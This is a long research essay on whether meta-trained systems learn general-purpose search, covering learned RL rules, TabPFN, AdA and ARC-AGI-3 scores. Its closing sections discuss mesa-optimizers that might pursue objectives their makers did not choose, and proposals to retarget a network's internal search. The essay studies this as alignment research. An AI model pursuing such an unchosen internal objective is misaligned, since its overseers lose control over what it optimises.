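The meta-network is hard to interpret, and Luo had to reset and transplant its memory to find out what it did. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for rules that people can read. Their outer loop evolved loss functions built from up to 20 elementary operations. It repeatedly picked a good loss function, changed one operation at random, trained agents with the result and discarded the oldest loss function. The search tried about 20,000 loss functions in 72 hours on 300 processors.

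DQN trains a network Q to predict the total future reward of each action. Its loss is δ², where δ = Q − Y, Y = r + γ · max Q(next state), and γ is the discount. Starting from random formulas and training on both CartPole and LunarLander, the search rediscovered this loss. Training on CartPole alone gave the same formula without γ. Both rules reached the maximum score on their training tasks, so the CartPole score alone did not favor including the discount. But the discount matters on other tasks. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the value is 100 with γ = 0.99 and infinite without γ.

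Starting from DQN's loss and training on three grid worlds, with CartPole as a preliminary hurdle, the search found a rule named DQNReg:

loss = 0.1 · Q + δ²

For a fixed target Y, the loss is lowest where 0.1 + 2(Q − Y) = 0, which gives Q = Y − 0.05. If the network can set every value separately, the agent therefore behaves as though the reward for each step were 0.05 lower. This hardly matters in CartPole, where the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. But we can tell from the formula, without running an experiment, that if the reward were 0.01 per step, the agent would do best to drop the pole at once.

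Co-Reyes and colleagues report that DQNReg scored higher than DQN, PPO, and an improved version of DQN on all four Atari games in their table. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best of the others. The margins are uncertain because the baseline scores came from earlier papers, while DQNReg's came from its best snapshot.

DQNReg is a small change to a human-designed algorithm, and the search language allowed only rules of DQN's general type. LPG and DiscoRL can express many more rules, but the rules are harder to read. The published tests don't settle which approach transfers better, because they use different games and baselines. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that there had been a severe lack of comparisons between such methods.

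### What gradient descent contributes

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and increasing a single weight raises the odds of the first. The gradient of log π with respect to this weight is 0.5 after the first action and −0.5 after the second. If a rule outputs π̂ = 1 after both, the changes to the weight cancel on average. If only the first action gives a reward, and the rule outputs 1 after it and −1 after the second, both changes are +0.5. With a step size of 1, one update then raises the probability of the first action to 0.62.

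Gradient descent can thus make any action more or less likely in any differentiable network, but only the rule determines which actions to favour. Gaspard's untrained rule tests this directly, since it used the same gradients and optimizer as the trained one. Its agents scored within 0.01 of random play on the generated games, on a scale where DQN scores 1. After meta-training, the rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap to DQN on the three groups of training games, and 96% on four new games from the same generator.

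One rule can train both a table for a grid world and a convolutional network for Atari because it uses the gradient and its input leaves out observations and action identities. This part of the transfer comes from hand-written mathematics. Meta-training has to supply the part that concerns rewards, such as which earlier action deserves credit for a late reward, and the weaknesses appear there. Gaspard's training games gave a reward at every step and lasted only 128 steps. In Acrobot, every step costs a point until the agent builds up enough momentum to reach the goal. Agents trained by his rule still almost always failed at this after 500,000 steps, though four of the five had learned to reach the goal by four million. DQN was close to its final score by 500,000.

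None of these experiments separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of the restricted input. SymLA restricts its input in a similar way but adapts without gradient descent on the agent's weights. It transferred from a grid world to CartPole, so the restriction alone may account for some of the transfer. No in-context agent has made a transfer comparable to LPG's from grid worlds to Atari.

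## Would a broad enough training distribution produce general search?

The update rules that Oh and colleagues discovered did better on new games when training covered a larger and more varied set of environments. Some writers go further and argue that if the training tasks vary enough, storing a solution for each one will take too much capacity, and the outer loop will produce a network that searches for solutions to problems it has never met.

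### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues count optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that a given level of performance always requires some minimum number of bits. These can come from the outer loop, which tunes the network in advance, or from the network itself, by searching at run time.

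Their toy model weighs these options against each other. The training tasks fall into N kinds, and each kind needs a completely different policy. The outer loop has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits to whatever task comes up, and divides the rest evenly among the N kinds. Each kind then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the outer loop settles on the x that makes this total largest.

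Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build, so x can be at most 10. With ten kinds of task, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits, and search alone gives each 10. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind one bit, while search alone still gives each 10. Search gives more than tuning whenever the number of kinds exceeds the number of bits needed to build one more bit of search, which here is 100.

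Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that tuning for one kind of task never helps with another. If ten heuristics could together handle all 1,000 kinds, the outer loop could give each heuristic 100 of its 1,000 bits, and stored heuristics would beat search again. N therefore measures how varied the tasks are, and a generator that draws a billion mazes of one type may leave N at 1.

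The model also assumes that a search procedure is about equally hard to build however varied the tasks are, because the search algorithm is the same for every task. But search requires predicting the effects of actions, and in an unfamiliar environment that may be harder than the search itself. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) leaves this difficulty out of its definition of general-purpose search, which covers finding a plan but not gathering information or building a model of the environment.

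Hubinger and colleagues add that hand-written optimization inside a system reduces the need for the network to learn its own. Learned optimizers, which receive gradients, are therefore worse places to look for learned search than in-context agents.

### Does training favour compact policies?

Another argument is that training favors simple networks, and search is a compact way to store many solutions. Suppose a network has to read one particular maze and output the path through it. Storing a route of 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take 4,000. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that an outer loop with a strong enough preference for short programs could produce a general maze solver from a single training maze. On this argument, the training mazes don't need to be varied if the solution is long enough.

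But the maze solver takes longer to run than the stored route. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on run time to favour heuristics worked out in advance, as a penalty on length favours search. A network with a fixed number of layers has limited time to compute each output, so both pressures act on it.

Network size has opposing effects on whether training produces search. A small network cannot store many solutions, which pushes the outer loop towards compressed ones. A large network can represent more algorithms, including search procedures too complicated for a small one, but it can also store more solutions. We can't tell from the argument alone whether scaling up a network makes search more likely.

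johnswentworth bases the preference for compactness on the geometry of the weights. If a policy depends on only 100 of a network's 1,000 weights, the other 900 can take almost any value. The policy then occupies a larger region of the space of possible weights than one that needs 500 particular values, and training is more likely to come across it.

Ivan Vendrov, in a comment under the post, says the compactness argument is wrong for current machine learning. He argues that gradient descent with weight decay finds networks with small weights, which need not mean a short program. He also says that if the geometric argument were right, developers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance drops sharply beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replies that a network in which half the directions are free to vary already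 occupies a very large region, and that the free directions need not correspond to individual weights that one could delete. He says he has some mathematics that hints at a link between small weights and simplicity, and Vendrov says this could change his mind.

Small experiments partly support johnswentworth's view. A preference for simplicity explained why Wurgaft and colleagues' networks generalized early in training, but memorized solutions could still replace the general ones later.

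Even if a search procedure would score best, gradient descent may not find it, because it improves a network by small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves the score. A network could get stuck with heuristics that every small change makes worse.

### One search for many subproblems

johnswentworth's own addition is an argument from recursion. A good planner breaks a problem into subproblems, and each subproblem is itself a search. If the network has one procedure that accepts any goal, it can call that procedure again for each subproblem, which takes less space than a separate routine for each. The usefulness of subproblems therefore favours a retargetable search over one with a fixed goal.

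One objection is that efficient search relies on heuristics, and heuristics are specialised. Distance to the destination is a good guide on a road trip but doesn't help with running an online debate. johnswentworth gives two replies. First, a planner can generate heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. For example, if it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and the planner can use the length of that line to decide which corridors to try first. Second, he argues that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar does well to settle on a time first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

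If heuristics depend on the environment, a network can learn them in training and reuse them for new goals in the same environment. It would then adapt well to new rewards in a familiar environment but badly to an unfamiliar one. Vintix followed roughly this pattern on a smaller scale, adapting to altered physics but failing on new objects. To transfer to new environments, a network must generate heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints, so it must first know what they are.

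Vendrov says the existence of general methods for generating heuristics moved him substantially towards expecting learned search. But he thinks the recursion argument applies only to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly, and not to transformers. This objection has less force for today's models than it had in 2022, since a language model that writes out its reasoning also reuses its weights, with each piece of text it writes becoming input for the next.

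Oliver Sourbut objects to the definition because it seems to count solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, a method that works on a wide range of problems and returns the best answer without comparing candidates. On that reading, a transformer that had learned exact least squares would contain a general-purpose search over linear functions. *Searching for Search*, another post from the same community, says that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks and don't know exactly what "search" is. This makes the prediction hard to test by examining a network's internals, so behaviour on new tasks remains the main evidence.

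### Coverage and the unseen remainder

The argument against this is that broader training mainly increases coverage. The network learns more heuristics and each new task is more likely to resemble an old one, so performance rises without any search. Training will also always leave out more tasks than it includes. A screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, a number with 4,933 digits, and no training set will contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

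The size of the remainder is weaker evidence than it seems. There are infinitely many linear functions of eight variables, yet the networks of Raventós and colleagues handled new ones after training on a few tens of thousands. A network needs to have seen the regularities that a new task relies on, and a few thousand tasks may contain them all. The stronger half of the objection is that heuristics remain more efficient than search wherever tasks share structure, as the version of the toy model with ten heuristics suggests.

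In defence of search, Thane Ruthenis argues that living things face direct pressure towards generality because they regularly meet problems they could not have memorised, and failure can be fatal. He sees a similar pressure in machine learning, where training rarely repeats an example. This is a good reason to expect a network to do well on new examples from its training distribution. But it creates no pressure to solve problems that the distribution cannot produce, because the outer loop never scores them.

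Adding tasks, drawing them from more varied sources and enlarging the network also have different effects, though people often call all three "scale". About 8,192 tasks from one dataset were enough for GPICL, whereas models trained on linear functions from a cap of the sphere succeeded everywhere on it only when the cap was widened to about 120°. A larger network can store more tasks but also has room for a general method. Celo2 transferred widely after training on four tiny classifiers, which shows that built-in structure can replace a good deal of task variety.

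Lampinen and colleagues similarly conclude that training a language model on sequences in which context helps does not guarantee any particular kind of general in-context learning. The outcome depends on how the data interact with the network's own biases, whether training lasts long enough, and whether a shortcut or memorising would suffice. They add that a model trained only on recorded text may have trouble when it has to act and learn from the consequences.

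### Synthetic tables, real tables

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, is an in-context learner for data tables. It reads rows with known answers together with rows whose answers are missing, and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. Its outer loop trained it on millions of artificial tables and no real ones. To make a table, a generator draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each quantity from its causes with simple functions such as small neural networks and decision trees, and picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the answer.

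Hollmann and colleagues report that on real classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest other methods after four hours of tuning. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limit to 50,000 rows. These results are among the best evidence that broad synthetic training can produce a practical learning procedure, and they support the view that variety can replace real examples.

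TabPFN's generator is public, so we can say fairly exactly what its training data shared with the real tables used to test it. In both, a few columns often determine the answer, others are irrelevant, and the relationship tends to be smooth or to change at thresholds. The designers built these regularities into the generator, so the real tables are a new family with shared structure. TabPFN would probably fail on a table of card numbers and check digits, which depends on arithmetic that such a generator is unlikely to produce, though this would be easy to test.

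By the Bayesian argument, a perfectly trained TabPFN would make very good statistical predictions under one broad prior. It returns an answer without visibly trying alternatives, so whether it also counts as search depends on the definition of search that Sourbut disputes.

### A vast space of tasks in one world

In 2023, Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind tested broad training in reinforcement learning with their Adaptive Agent (AdA), which acts in a simulated three-dimensional world of simple objects. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules, such as one that turns two objects into a third when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to find them by experiment. The number of possible tasks is enormous, and an automatic curriculum picked ones slightly beyond what the agent could already do.

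With its weights frozen, AdA adapted to new tasks within a few minutes, about as fast as human players. Bauer and colleagues also found that it adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. These results from one system support each part of the case for breadth.

The new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, with the same world, sorts of object and form of rule. AdA also receives its goal as an input, so it can be retargeted among goals that the designers' notation can express. The experiments didn't test it in a world where rules took another form. DeepMind did not release the world, and later work has mostly used a simplified open version on a grid. Alexander Nikulin and colleagues recorded complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks there and found that the usual in-context methods trained on them struggled with new and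 varied tasks. Those methods imitate recorded data, while AdA learned from its own actions with a curriculum, so this result doesn't show that training on varied tasks fails.

### Games without instructions

Frontier language models have the broadest training of any system, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly what it includes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, tests how well they learn games without instructions. The model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules, goal, list of objects or rewards along the way (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

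The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score on the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished, rose from 0.51% at the March launch to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol set the record.

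In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher, but by how much depends on the harness, the program that passes the screen to the model and returns its chosen action. ARC Prize now reports results for two. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own maker designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier play stays available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

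| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in about two months.

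Both columns of the table use the same weights, so the gap between their scores comes from what the model can remember. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of an in-context learner's state largely determined how well it learned, and the harness controls how much of Astra's state survives between moves. Astra scored 96.7% with its history and no extra reasoning, 34 points more than with only its notes and maximum reasoning. The Standard score therefore measures learning and note-taking together. ARC Prize still considers it the fair way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

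Other results point the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation raised Sol's score too. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. They report that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. ARC Prize has not verified the 95.35% figure, and Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Anyone designing a harness can also see the public games, so the figure is weaker evidence of learning than a score on the unpublished games would be.

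### Is Astra searching?

Astra's efficiency is the part of the result most relevant to search. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve, and reports that brute-force methods still do. Trying actions more or less at random until something worked would not be so efficient, so Astra must be working out the rules from little evidence, and then either planning with them or recognising a familiar kind of game and using a stored approach.

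Astra's notes suggest that it was planning. In the Standard harness, it kept a compact symbolic record of objects, coordinates and rules, along with ordered lists of moves it intended to make. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a path-finding program, then another with rules for combat and one that modelled the patrols. It also compared its predictions with what it observed. The search procedure is therefore in code that anyone can read. Each program was for a single game, and the model's general ability was writing a suitable program for each new game. The model and its code together come closer to general-purpose search, as johnswentworth defines it, than anything else described so far.

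OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so a stored approach remains possible. Astra probably had not memorised the answers, because the games were unpublished, but it could have trained on thousands of similar games, which a company could generate in the same format after seeing the public ones. In that case the test would be a new task from the same family, and the jump since July would show what targeted training can do. If Astra had trained only on ordinary text, code and other games, the test would be a new family with shared structure, and the transfer would be much more impressive. In either case the test would not be unrelated to the training data, since people designed the games to rely on basic knowledge of objects and space that text and video games also contain.

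ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. One reason it gives is that all the games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals. A learner that assumed every effect has one fixed cause would do well on all of them, but its skill might not transfer to a game with dice. Two cells that give rewards at random could similarly mislead an agent trained in a dark room.

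## What failures outside the training distribution show

A learner that mastered ARC-AGI-3 and then did badly at a game with dice would join a long list. VeLO taught the simulated Ant only to stand still when its gradients came from evolution strategies, Vintix did no better than random at picking objects from a bin, and transformers trained on linear functions went on fitting linear functions to quadratic data. Results like these suggest an argument:

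1. A general search procedure would work on new task families.
2. Meta-trained systems fail on new task families.
3. So meta-training has not produced a general search procedure.
4. So meta-training is unlikely to produce one.

Each step is weaker than it looks, though some failures do count heavily against search.

### A good planner behind a narrow input

A system with a correct search procedure can still fail if the search receives the wrong input. Suppose a program can find the shortest route on any grid map, but its map reader recognizes only two symbols, one for open ground and one for walls, and treats everything else as open ground. On a map that marks a lake with a third symbol, the program returns a straight 9-step route across the water, although the shortest dry route takes 15 steps. The search found the shortest route on the map it received, so adding the lake symbol to the map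 reader would fix the system without any change to the search.

*Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, points out that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could beat the best human player but could not play on board sizes absent from its training, while even amateurs adapt to them fairly well. The talk reasonably treats this as a sign of narrow skill. But the failure doesn't show that AlphaGo lacks search, because its designers wrote a search through possible moves into the program. It fails on other board sizes because the trained networks that guide the search accept only one.

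People fail outside familiar conditions too. *Searching for Search* describes how chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices, because they see common groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Masters can still reason about a random board, but their memory depends on regularities that the random board lacks. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every procedure depends on some regularity. The opening premise is therefore defensible only for families that some known algorithm can learn, and only when the system can read the format. Under these conditions, fewer failures count as evidence against search.

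### Failures of scale

Meta-trained systems fail on some new families of tasks, but not all. VeLO did well on models that learn a scene from photographs, which were absent from its meta-training. Some of its clearest failures came on familiar kinds of network, when the networks were larger or the runs longer than those in its meta-training. Hand-designed optimizers also fail without tuning. On its worst tasks, Adam with one fixed step size did hardly better than VeLO.

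Failures of scale still matter as evidence, because a procedure that searches should be good at recovering from them. Suppose the step size of 2/3, trained on parabolas with curvatures from 1 to 2, is applied to f(x) = ½·10x² from x = 1, where f is 5. A single step goes to −5.67 and raises f to about 161, and further steps diverge. A search rule could instead compare f before and after a trial step, and halve the step size until f falls. The second trial then goes to −2.33, where f is 27, and the third goes to −0.67, where f is 2.2, so the rule accepts it. The two extra trials prevent the divergence without any training on a curvature of 10.

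The added rule is a very small search, since it scores candidates and keeps one that improves. VeLO receives the training loss and could in principle detect that a run is going wrong. Its divergence on large models is evidence that it doesn't use this information well outside its training range. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the loss is noisy and VeLO can't test an update and undo it without using more steps. A general search procedure might also fail under those restrictions.

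Other failures occur on new kinds of tasks. Vintix's new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, and Llama-3-8B performed close to chance on a sorting rule that a GPT-2 model could learn when trained on it. These cases support the argument's second premise much better than the failures on long runs do.

### Which part failed?

We can conclude from a failure that meta-training produced no general procedure only if we know that the procedure itself failed. Sometimes experimenters have recovered much of the performance by changing something else and leaving the learned system's weights alone. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning and play. VeLO coped better with long runs when Metz and colleagues let it update the network it was training less often.

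The result of a test can also depend on when in training it is run. Some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks generalized early in training and later switched to identifying the training tasks. An experimenter who tested only the final network would conclude that training had never produced the general method.

However, if defenders of search can always blame the interface, the memory or the length of training, no failure will ever count against it. Anyone who blames another part should be able to show that the system succeeds once that part is repaired, with the learning procedure still frozen. The repair must not solve the task itself. For example, GPICL did much better on CIFAR10 when given features from a network trained on ImageNet, but that network had already learned a great deal about photographs.

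Failures close to the training data are harder to excuse. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* reports that language models tended to give the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem even for altered versions where that answer no longer made sense. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host doesn't know where the car is and reveals a goat by luck, switching wins only half the time. A model that recommends switching in both versions has probably recognised the puzzle without working it out. Both versions are short passages of ordinary text, so neither an unfamiliar format nor a lack of memory can explain the error.

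A system can also fail by competently doing the wrong thing. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the rewards of the heart and the trap, the recurrent agent still found its way to the hearts and lost points. Either a search procedure with a fixed internal goal or a stored habit of walking towards hearts would produce this behaviour. A drop in reward alone doesn't show whether an agent has lost its competence or is still pursuing the old goal.

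### From "has not" to "will not"

The last step of the argument predicts future failures from past ones. Many of the systems that failed were small or narrowly trained. In 2022, VeLO became unreliable when training models with more than roughly 500 million parameters. In 2026, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters after a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 under a comparable harness rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. In both cases, a forecast that the limit would hold would have been wrong.

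The later results are strong evidence against a general pessimism about transfer, but weaker evidence that training will produce general search, because of how these systems improved. Celo2 succeeded partly because its designers built in Muon's matrix formula, and the user still has to choose the step size. Astra's training data are secret and may have included many similar games. *Deep Learning with Python* argues that developers patch failing prompts one at a time without fixing the underlying weakness, and that patched prompts still fail after small changes. If later successes come from such patches, they are evidence of wider coverage, but not much evidence about search.

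Ivan Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives critics a better reason for doubt than the record of failures. It argues that search uses too much compute and memory for training to favour it. A network with a fixed amount of compute may do better by using all of it on a good policy, even if a search procedure would be a shorter program.

*Searching for Search* adds a difficulty specific to transformers, whose layers don't share weights. If a search evaluates plans at five stages of the computation, the network has to learn five copies of the evaluation procedure, which removes much of the saving in length.

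This criticism gives a reason to expect failures in advance, so observing them supports it. It applies only to search inside a single pass through the network, so it doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning or, like Astra, write search programs.

### Transfer as proof of search

Conversely, success on new families can just as easily seem to prove that a system is searching, on the assumption that a system without general search would fail.

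A robot that keeps its right hand on the wall is a counterexample. It will find the exit of any maze without loops, whatever the maze's size, shape or colour, and it does so without using a map, planning or comparing routes. Its rule transfers to infinitely many mazes because the passages in each one form a single branching tree. In such a maze with 100 cells, there are 99 passages and the robot walks each at most twice, so it reaches any cell within 198 moves. In a maze with loops, the robot may circle forever without reaching a goal in the middle.

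Several successes described earlier have explanations of this kind. Transformers trained on ReLU networks did well on cubic functions because ReLU networks can approximate them. After learning on toy environments, LPG could train agents on Atari partly because backpropagation works on any differentiable network. In Celo2's comparison with Muon, the learned part did about as well as plain momentum.

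A calculation with invented numbers shows when either argument works. Suppose that we begin by thinking that a system is as likely to contain general search as to rely on heuristics. The test uses an awkward format, on which a searching system would fail 70% of the time and a heuristic one 95% of the time. If the system fails, the probability that it searches drops only from 50% to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%

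If an experimenter fixes the format so that a searching system would fail only 10% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability of search to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. How much a success raises that probability depends on how often heuristics also succeed on the new family. If they succeed 60% of the time, it rises only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%. If they succeed 5% of the time, it rises to about 95%.

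A failure is informative when the format is familiar, and a success is informative when the task family lacks regularities that the system's heuristics could use. Most published tests change the format and the structure together, or change neither by much. Efficiency can also be informative. In the 100-cell maze, the wall-following robot may need as many as 186 moves to reach a cell 12 steps away, so counting moves would distinguish it from a robot that plans its route. For the same reason, Astra's low number of actions is better evidence of planning than its success alone.

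### Three hypotheses

Most of the systems here seem to fall somewhere between having general search and having nothing of interest, a possibility both arguments leave out. Some only recognise tasks. Others have a learned procedure that works out new tasks from data, but only within certain scales, run lengths or regularities. The table compares both kinds with general search on four tests, assuming the system can read its input and has enough memory.

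| Test | Task recognition | Learned procedure with limited reach | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Improves until it has identified a task, then stays level | Improves up to about the training length, then stalls or gets worse | Keeps improving or stops at a good solution |
| Rescaled inputs | Treats the task as the nearest stored one, and more data don't help | Works near the training scale and gets worse further away | Does about as well, perhaps after some extra trials |
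| New kinds of reward | Behaves as it would under the most similar familiar reward | Succeeds if the reward requires only comparisons that it learned to make | Comes close to an algorithm designed for the new reward |
| New families | Usually near chance | Succeeds if the family has the regularities that it uses | Succeeds on most families that a known algorithm can learn from the same data |

The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on a few dozen linear functions fit the task recognition column, since they did badly on any function outside their list. VeLO's decline near 200,000 steps fits the middle column, as does the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions, whose error rose from 0.0006 at the training scale to 0.58 when they tripled the inputs. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would also fail on some rescaled inputs, so a procedure in the middle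 column may be as useful as one that people designed.

The result of one test is rarely enough to place a system in a single column of the table. Disco103 did well on Catch across a millionfold range of reward sizes, which looks like general search, but in Gaspard's comparison it lost to DQN on both tasks from outside its training set. Researchers have rarely run all four tests on one system, so many published results are compatible with two of the columns.

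### Mesa-search and mesa-control

The table describes behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that a search inside a network might pursue an objective its makers did not choose. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes selection, which tries out candidates and scores them, from control, which steers a process as it happens. A thermostat is a controller because it changes the temperature without comparing possible futures. Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimization, but Demski thinks this definition is too narrow and wants the word to cover both.

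Demski applies the distinction to trained networks in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher internally runs an optimization algorithm, such as a planner. A mesa-controller is any system that effectively steers towards an objective, whether by searching, acting like a thermostat or having memorized what works. Richard Ngo objected that this includes every highly competent policy, so Demski narrowed the definition to systems that are not totally myopic, which roughly means they do more than give the best answer to each question on its own. He says he isn't sure how to define this exactly.

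He favors a broad definition mainly because the consequences matter more than the algorithm. A searcher and a controller that are equally effective at pursuing a bad objective are equally worrying. He also thinks there is no sharp line between them, and lists strategies ranging from brute-force search, through heuristic search and methods such as Newton's, to direct calculation, decision trees and lookup tables.

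The learning procedures in the earlier sections fall at different points in this series. The rule that divides the gradient by the estimated curvature is Newton's method in one dimension. Ridge regression is a direct calculation, and the network that stores 2, 3 and 7 and picks the best match is close to a lookup table. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues) proposes that transformers perform well because of a bias towards mesa-optimization, which it describes as a learned process that runs within a single pass through the network. Such a process may be hard to redirect. A network that computes least squares has squared error built into its formula, so new examples change its answer but not what it minimises.

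Demski suggests that the important question may be whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to act. Without such a representation, he argues, there is little reason for a system that misbehaves in one situation to misbehave in the same direction in another. In the 9×9 grid example, new reward records give the comparer a new destination, while the settler has only a rule for where to stop.

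### Retargeting the search

If a system keeps its objective separate, an engineer might change that objective directly. johnswentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and called it "Just Retarget the Search". An engineer would find the network's internal concept for the desired goal, find its search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. It then wouldn't matter which goal training had produced, which removes the problem that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Someone would still have to choose the right goal, and johnswentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

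The method assumes that the network has concepts that match the goals people care about, and that it contains a retargetable search. Rohin Shah, in the comments, expects the second assumption to be false for the systems that matter. He points out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider a million and choose the best, but then most of the work is generating those million.

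Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of optimization, and picking the best of a million takes about 20. If the network needs all 332 bits, the process that generates the million candidates has to supply the other 312. An engineer who changed only the final choice would redirect about 6% of the optimization, and the candidates would still be plans for the old goal.

johnswentworth replies that a network can generate heuristics for new goals, and that it needs a retargetable search for its subproblems anyway. The engineer would change only the outermost goal, and the search would go on choosing its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to rely more on knowledge of their particular domains.

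Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still work, but the heuristics that judge who is winning would no longer help, and the tables of solved endgames would be useless. Someone would have to build new heuristics, probably through a separate learning process. johnswentworth's claim that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal is therefore doubtful in chess, where changing only the goal makes them useless.

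How much an engineer could redirect a trained system depends on which of the three hypotheses is true. A system that recognises tasks has no general objective to edit, and changing its cue can only select another stored behaviour. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls such a system an amortized optimizer because it has learned a mapping from inputs to solutions, whereas a direct optimizer picks actions by how well they score. An engineer can redirect a learned procedure with limited reach through its ordinary input, such as gradients or rewards, within the range where it works. Metz and colleagues did this mildly when they gave VeLO the loss on held-out data.

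The full method would apply only to general search. Anyone can change the goal of the search in Astra's path-finding programs by editing the code, but Astra would still decide what to use the programs for. Retargeting Astra itself would require finding the outermost goal in its weights, if it has one there.
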